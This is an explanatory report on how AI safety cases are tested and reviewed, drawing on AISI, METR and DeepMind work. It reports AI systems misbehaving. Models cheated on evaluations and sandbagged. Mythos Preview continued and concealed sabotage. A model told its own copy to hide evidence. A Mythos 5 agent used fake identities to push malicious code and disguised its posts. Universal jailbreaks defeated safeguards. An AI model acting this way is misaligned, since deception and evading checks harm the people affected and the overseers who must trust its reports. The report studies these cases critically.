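AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

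Those three successes refuted any claim that the model could not carry out such an attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The exact interval for that result is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the interval for the earlier version. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare such small samples, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large 37% of the time. These 20 attempts therefore do not establish that the success rate doubled.

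AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never completed it, while the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned in April not to read too much into the failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never showed how it would handle the industrial part. A developer who had cited that failure as proof that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would soon have had to withdraw the claim. Both versions also had the same name, so the released model can differ from the tested one even when nobody has announced a new model.

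Success on a cyber range is limited evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. AISI's ranges have no defenders who respond to the attack, and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

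A high test score also doesn't establish that a model will cause harm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions sceptics' argument about Mythos Preview: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the ability is harmless, because developers usually release such models with filters that block dangerous requests.

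### Tests of safeguards

The filters also need testing. In a safeguard test, evaluators pose as attackers and try to make a model give answers that its developer has tried to block. A method that works is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests to the same model, so an attacker who has it doesn't need to find a new method for each one.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. One successful jailbreak is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past a system's safeguards, just as one success at a task refutes a claim that the model can't do it.

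Developers can still make the weaker claim that breaking the safeguards takes a lot of skill and time. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. For the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the newer one, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

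This is progress, but seven hours is only how long one team needed. A more skilled or luckier team might be faster, so the figure is an upper bound on the effort required. If someone publishes a jailbreak, then until the developer fixes the weakness, the next attacker may need only minutes. A safety case that relies on jailbreaking being difficult must therefore also show that the developer would notice a new jailbreak and fix it quickly, which depends on the company's staff and monitoring.

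The result also does not carry over to other systems or subjects. Biological misuse is one of the areas developers defend best, and AISI often found the same system's safeguards much easier to break in other areas. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most.

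AISI did not name the two systems. It publishes such results to show general trends, without identifying models or companies. That protects the developers' cooperation and perhaps their customers, but a reader of a safety case cannot tell whether the 10 minutes or the seven hours applied to the system it covers.

Breaking the safeguards also doesn't prove that the model's answers would help anyone. AISI notes that it measured how readily the models complied, so the result doesn't show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could use it. A developer could accept the jailbreak result and still argue that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, but it would then be back to defending a claim about what the model can't do.

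### Models that recognise a test

As models work more on their own, safety cases have to include claims about what a model will do as well as what it can do, for example that it will not sabotage the work it is given. Evaluators test such claims by placing the model in an invented situation and watching how it behaves. This works only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

AISI has built scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has an opportunity to undermine safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute used these scenarios to test four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so the evidence about GPT-5 was weaker regardless of how it behaved.

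A later round used 297 scenarios and included pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that no model sabotaged the research unprompted. If each scenario counts as one independent run, the arithmetic above gives a sabotage rate of at most about 1% for a model that completed all of them.

That figure would hold for real use only if the scenarios were a fair sample of it and the models behaved the same way in both. The same study gives a reason to doubt the second condition. When AISI asked the models to tell its scenarios apart from records of real use, all of them could do so reliably. A model that can spot a test when asked might not do so unasked, and might not behave differently if it did. But AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested,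 so the clean result does not establish how they would behave in real use.

AISI also gave the models a working history in which another model had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it hid this from the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the two 4.6 models. A model might never encounter such a history in ordinary use, but the result refutes any claim that Mythos Preview would always stop and report sabotage it found under way.

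A model could also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can sandbag when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found no case in which a model wrote that it meant to underperform. In a few cases, however, a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. AISI says the search could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the model's written reasoning. AISI has also tried to detect deception from a model's internal computations. This worked well for small models but became less accurate when a larger model did a more complicated task.

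METR (2026) faced a related problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model had tried to get round restrictions or instructed another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared the misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

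METR was reassured by OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour. This explains why it found the incidents reassuring and would worry if they stopped, a position that may otherwise look impossible to disprove. Without incidents, METR would lose its main evidence that the detection worked and could not tell an honest model from one that hid its misbehaviour. It thinks testing before release can't tell the two apart, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

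### Models that cheat

Cheating can make a score too high, whereas sandbagging would make it too low, and this undermines the rule that success proves an ability. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, reviewed the records of CAISI's past tests and found models that had looked up the answers to hacking challenges online. Other models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw but instead crashed a server by flooding it with traffic, which the automatic scoring counted as a success. On the benchmark where that happened, at least 4.8% of the records contained a success obtained by cheating. On the two public benchmarks they examined, the share was well under 1%.

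AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. According to The Decoder, all five models in the study tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's, which count only successful cheating. AISI's staff read through their test records by hand before publishing, and to the best of their knowledge, none of their reported results came from a model cheating.

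Asking a model about its behaviour is not a reliable way to check for cheating. When AISI questioned models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what the model did, which they may not have time to do in the last week before a release.

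METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
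|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but because METR's own measurement had failed, its independent check depended partly on the developer's numbers.

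A reviewer should count the cheating differently depending on what the developer claims. An answer obtained by cheating is no evidence against a claim that the model cannot complete a long software project, but every attempt to cheat refutes a claim that the model keeps to the rules. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. That would be a failure in a test of programming, but a worrying success in a test of whether a model can get information its operators meant to hide from it.

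### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI carried out the July runs, in which agents acted against real people, to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and the 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of them. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and had left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. Both choices were common practice.

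In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent had researched the project's maintainers and, when somebody challenged it in public, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

These events refute the claim that a model with safety training will deceive real people only if told to, because nobody had told this agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not told it to leave people alone either, since that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. These runs would therefore not refute a developer's claim that its model stays within bounds when given clear instructions.

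The runs are much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the 19 actions came from a single long effort by one agent. The five remaining models did nothing out of bounds in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs do not rule out a rate of 28%.

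AISI's mistakes make the rate still harder to interpret. In a number of runs, it set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. A model may be more inclined to break the rules when it faces an impossible task. AISI doesn't think this explains everything, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions to solve the task properly.

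It is also unclear whether the agent knew the people were real. AISI's analysis had produced "a mixed picture" when it published the report. If the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. But the maintainer was real whatever the agent believed. Researchers usually worry that models will recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Here a model may have mistaken the real world for a test, and the same mistake could cause harm in ordinary use.

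The runs are more relevant to the use of models inside AI companies than to the products customers use. Staff at these companies may run agents with fewer safeguards and wide access to systems.

They also showed that a test can itself be dangerous. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice until 28 July, when data left one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then stopped everything within about an hour. The agents had used the internet access AISI gave them, and never broke out of the machines they were confined to.

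AISI's study of cheating describes a separate incident in which a mistake in the set-up made a hacking task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. In both incidents, a badly designed task spoiled the measurement and may also have pushed a capable model towards targets that nobody had meant to include.

AISI is restricting internet access, watching runs live and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model that fails without it may be failing only because it lacks that access. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic enough despite the restrictions. But the more an evaluator restricts a test of dangerous abilities for safety, the more carefully a reviewer has to check whether a failure came from the model or from the restrictions.

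### Which claims a test can settle

The table sorts claims a developer might make in a safety case by what testing the model can show about them. A test that can support a claim can also refute it.

| Claim in the safety case | What a test can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a multi-step attack on a weakly defended network | Refute it | One genuine success is enough, while failures may come from weak elicitation |
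| No user can get past the safeguards | Refute it | One jailbreak is enough |
| The model never deceives people unless someone tells it to | Refute it | One clear case is enough, but good behaviour may be limited to tests |
| With these tools and this budget, the model succeeds at this task in fewer than 1% of attempts | Support it | About 300 independent runs without a success would do, if the model is trying |
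| These safeguards take experts longer to break than the previous version's | Support it | The same team can attack both versions and time itself, though another team might be faster |
| The model is no better at hacking than one already on sale | Support it | Evaluators can run both on the same tasks with the same large budgets |
| The model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test | Not reach it | Evaluators see the model only in tests, and it may recognise them |
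| The developer would notice a new jailbreak and close it quickly | Not reach it | This depends on the company's monitoring and staff |
| The developer has disclosed all its unfavourable results | Not reach it | Only the company's records and staff can show this |
| The chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year | Not reach it | No feasible number of runs is large enough, and the chance also depends on what people do with the model |

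## Reviewing the developer's written argument

A developer's safety argument can fail even if every test result in it is correct, because the results may not support the conclusion. Reviewers look for such faults by reading the argument and, if they can, questioning the developer. Google DeepMind gave the reviewers of one of its safety cases little beyond the published paper, while Anthropic gave METR unpublished documents and answered its questions at length.

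### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming while staff used it inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

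DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The argument's first premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can cause severe harm only if it is capable of both stealth and situational awareness. The second is that it lacks at least one of these. Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

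The reviewers mainly disputed the first premise. They think a model with only one of the two abilities could still cause severe harm. A stealthy model with no awareness might find the information it needs in its prompt, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If they are right, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities, which is much harder. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and these judgements are independent. It can then be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one of them, but only 81% sure that it lacks both. The judgements probably aren't independent, though, because a model that deliberately did badly could fail both sets of tests.

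The part of the first premise about stealth relies on a comparison with human employees. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph stating the idea.

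DeepMind cited expert consensus for the awareness half of its argument, and the reviewers read the two works it cited. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without any awareness, and DeepMind had left these out.

### Do accidents count against a claim about sabotage?

Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents that required no stealth as counterexamples to the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million as a result.

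DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss falls below this threshold, and only the CrowdStrike incident meets it.

Whether the CrowdStrike outage refutes DeepMind's claim depends on which version of the claim is meant. The headline version says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" and doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to that assumption. DeepMind could reply that Google's oversight is better than CrowdStrike's, but it would then have to describe Google's oversight.

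Most of DeepMind's paper concerns a narrower claim, that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. An accident is weaker evidence against that claim. CrowdStrike's failure shows that one approved change can do enormous damage, but a saboteur would still have to find such a change and get it past the people checking it. Companies send out huge numbers of updates, and this one was disastrous by chance, which a saboteur can't rely on.

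However, a saboteur has two advantages over chance. It can search for a harmful change on purpose, and if it doesn't fear punishment, it only has to avoid notice until the change takes effect. The accident is therefore a reason to doubt that sabotage requires the stealth of the most skilled humans, but we can't infer from it how much stealth would be enough.

The reviewers also mention a closer match, the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid unauthorised bets. He deceived his overseers on purpose, even if he did not want the loss. DeepMind could still answer that he was one of the few people skilled enough to do it. Settling this would require collecting cases of insider sabotage and working out how skilled the culprits were and which controls they got past.

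In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later applied DeepMind's case to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but withdrew the premise about oversight.

### Twenty defeaters and three counter-cases

Two of the reviewers went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters, or specific doubts about it. DeepMind had already acknowledged half of them, including that an AI system might act too fast for its overseers, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that DeepMind had compared the model with very few people.

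Several of the new defeaters concern the software around the model. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, but inside a company a model also has tools, a memory and a prompt that may contain sensitive information. The model could chain together steps that each look harmless to a monitor. The reviewers described such a system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the model.

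DeepMind called the defeaters it listed (reasons its safety case might fail) important, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. This is probably the most damaging of the reviewers' findings, because DeepMind can't dispute doubts that it raised itself. Publishing the defeaters was still useful because it saved the reviewers work and warned readers.

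The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is an argument, laid out like a safety case, that the developer has not justified its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will occur.

**The tests cannot establish inability.** The reviewers give six arguments for this counter-case, any one of which would be enough to support it. One is that DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. A model with some awareness would have a reason and the means to fail a test of awareness, so DeepMind has to assume part of what it wants to prove. Another is that nine of the 11 awareness tests require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. They add that in safety engineering, systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which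 testing alone cannot establish.

**DeepMind relies too much on human oversight.** The paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. AI systems can also produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. In one of DeepMind's tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being caught. If staff use AI to write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors.

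**Reviewers need to check the company as well as test its product.** Aviation and nuclear regulators also want to know how a company controls changes, trains its staff and handles commercial pressure. Without a record of changes, test results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next.

The third counter-case would apply to almost any safety case a developer could write today, so it is a fair criticism of the field but does little to distinguish a good safety case from a bad one. The first two are more useful to DeepMind because it could answer parts of them by adding tests or describing its oversight.

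### Moderate and weak evidence

Barrett and colleagues also rated how well DeepMind's test results support its claims:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on those tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
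| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

To rate a claim, they asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail it only 20% of the time, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks stealth from 50% to about 83%. If a stealthy model would fail it 80% of the time, because it sandbags or the test mostly measures something else, a failure raises the chance to only about 54%.

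The reviewers did not assign numbers like these, because they thought any figures would be too subjective. "Moderate" and "weak" are their judgements, and other reviewers might choose different words. The two raters found that rating made them examine the evidence from new angles, but that the ratings themselves were "not directly useful".

The ratings show that there is reasonably good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but much weaker evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use, when it has tools and a memory and works over many sessions.

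### What DeepMind's reviewers could not see

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. DeepMind cited the safety case in the model's public documentation, but described its general approach to misalignment as exploratory. The distinction matters because the reviewers judged the gaps in the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict for a research paper.

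They also did not know what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". It could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. An error could do far more damage if use extended across Google. They could not find the records that usually accompany a safety case in other industries, such as a list of hazards and a target for reducing each risk. DeepMind may have such records but not have published them.

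The reviewers spent much of their time filling these gaps themselves by defining severe harm, describing the system and analysing how harm might come about. They say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing more work.

### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's pilot risk report, from the summer of 2025, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It examined nine ways a misaligned model could set up a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

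For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also shared samples of data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm, for example, that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. A model that learns not to write about deception may still deceive, and its reasoning would then falsely reassure the staff who read it.

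Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. This is the best argument for cooperative review, because Anthropic's first answer about its own training may have been wrong and no outsider could have discovered that from the published text.

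The correction also strengthened METR's main disagreement. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to pursue misaligned goals without writing about them. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, whereas recognising a test or deciding to keep quiet about a goal might be simple. METR considered such hidden goals unlikely in practice, given its experience with earlier models and the limits of Opus 4, and it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

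METR didn't need private material for some of its other objections. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in text as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. Anthropic also hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data at the company.

METR could not check everything it was told. To test the checklist answers, it arranged to interview employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one. That employee's account had no major inconsistencies with the answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown.

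An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. METR had also advised against training that puts needless pressure on a model's reasoning, and Anthropic proposed steps toward avoiding this in future models.

### Opus 4.6 and the limits of agreement

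METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. The review has two versions because Anthropic revised its 11 February report in response to METR's comments and sent the revision on 3 March. METR saw a draft of the internal critique and the five passages that Anthropic planned to redact. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major disagreements with the reasoning. The first was about Anthropic's alignment tests, which relied on artificial scenarios without a thorough analysis of whether the model recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that made it suspect the tests had missed other problems. It had found 19 runs in its own time-horizon measurements in which Opus 4.6 cheated, and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models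 in the same way. METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

The second disagreement was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR doubted these claims but still accepted the conclusion, partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR says it would have been less confident otherwise. Anthropic did not have this evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

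Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns but added to another. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for ones that reward power-seeking, and the scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Staff had given those a basic check by hand, and after hearing this and other details, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed problems with the method of an experiment that tested whether the model could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the published score probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

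After the revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misaligned goals, although earlier stages of training could also produce them. METR changed its rating of the claim this argument supported from "mostly agree" to "agree", but left its other ratings unchanged, including "uncertain" on hidden goals. Anthropic could fix the problem with the reinforcement learning argument by rewording it, but resolving the uncertainty about hidden goals would have taken new experiments.

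### A survey of sixteen employees

METR discussed the survey again in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on the survey.

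The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought so. Its published system card adds that five of them had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic then contacted those five individually and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR had already pointed out in March that people might feel pressure to change their answers in such a conversation.

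The unpublished questionnaire revealed a worse problem. Its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result from sixteen people could not have shown that the chance was very low. The survey's title and wording might also have nudged staff towards saying that the model was not capable enough.

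METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The published argument had other visible weaknesses. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that AI systems could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

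Anthropic privately gave METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. This helped, but METR still thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field in months of public use. It said it "would likely disagree" based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone.

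### Redactions and the right to publish

A reviewer who has seen the full text can tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR considers what a developer has removed, whether its stated reasons are true, whether the cuts strike a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements.

In 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions small and justified. The redactions mostly covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, but it did not publish the estimate.

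In the March 2026 review, METR judged five redactions and accepted them all, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, but that it was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also stated. The fifth was labelled as protecting public safety, and METR thought the label should have mentioned operational security too.

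This kind of check covers only what a developer includes in its report and then redacts, so a developer could avoid it by leaving an awkward fact out from the start. In March, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published facts it had disclosed only in private correspondence. In May there were no redactions to judge, although much of the evidence was unpublished.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes in 2025. In 2026 it had a general right to veto publication while the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and made no redactions in May. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was doing the reviews, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. METR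 wants future agreements to cover only redactions, not a general veto. DeepMind's reviewers, who had no confidential information to protect, faced no such restrictions.

### Which faults each kind of review can find

Reviewers can find most flaws in reasoning from the published text alone. These include undefined terms, sources that don't support the claim, tests that overlap, and routes to harm that the developer overlooked. On their first reading, DeepMind's reviewers noticed many of the problems they later worked out in detail. Most of METR's objections were also about reasoning, even though METR had far more information.

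Reviewers need unpublished evidence to learn how a developer produced its results. METR could not have found the missing survey answer or the pressure on the model's reasoning in any public document. Such evidence can also show that an objection is unfounded. METR withdrew some objections after hearing Anthropic's explanations, and DeepMind might have been able to answer some of the 20 defeaters from its files. A review based only on the published text will therefore probably miss some serious faults and raise some objections that the developer could easily answer.

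Neither kind of review can establish that a model isn't hiding its abilities or goals. DeepMind's reviewers thought sandbagging undermined the tests, and METR remained uncertain after weeks of questions and answers. More documents would not have helped much, since the developers didn't know whether their models were hiding anything either.

Reviewers also cannot be sure that a developer has told them everything, or that it knows everything itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in a later Anthropic risk report. For eleven months, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. An outside reviewer could have read a sound argument about those filters and not thought to ask whether they ran everywhere.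 Someone working inside the company, as METR has since done at several developers, has a better chance of noticing such a gap.

### Who picks the reviewer, and when

The reviewers of DeepMind's case chose it themselves and had nothing to lose by criticising it, but DeepMind had no obligation to respond. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, which gave METR access but left Anthropic free to invite someone else next time. A less scrupulous developer could pick a reviewer who is likely to agree with it.

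METR's reviews contain sharper criticism than a deferential reviewer would publish. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. The risk probably was low, so this agreement is not a sign of bias, but the arrangement has not yet been tested in a case where METR thinks the risk is high. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web.

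One remedy is to have someone other than the developer's managers choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

All four reviews came out after the models were in use. The review of DeepMind's safety case appeared about a year after the paper. DeepMind had expected the case to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months, so the argument had probably expired by then. METR took about three weeks to review the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and seven to ten weeks for each of the other two. Even three weeks is a long time to hold back a finished model, although a developer could submit a draft of its argument while still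 training the model.

An earlier review would also have less evidence to use. Both of METR's 2026 verdicts relied partly on public use of Opus 4.6. Before release, METR would have had to base its May verdict mostly on Anthropic's evidence, which METR considered inadequate. If developers bore the burden of proof, as Buhl and colleagues propose, Anthropic would have had to produce better evidence before releasing the model.

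## Checking a developer's systems and practices from the inside

AI companies use their strongest models internally, often before releasing them to customers. The models write code, run experiments and help to train and monitor other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public product has. A safety case for this internal use depends partly on facts about the company. The developer assumes that its monitoring covers what its AI agents do, that the agents cannot exceed their permissions, and that staff act on alerts before harm occurs.

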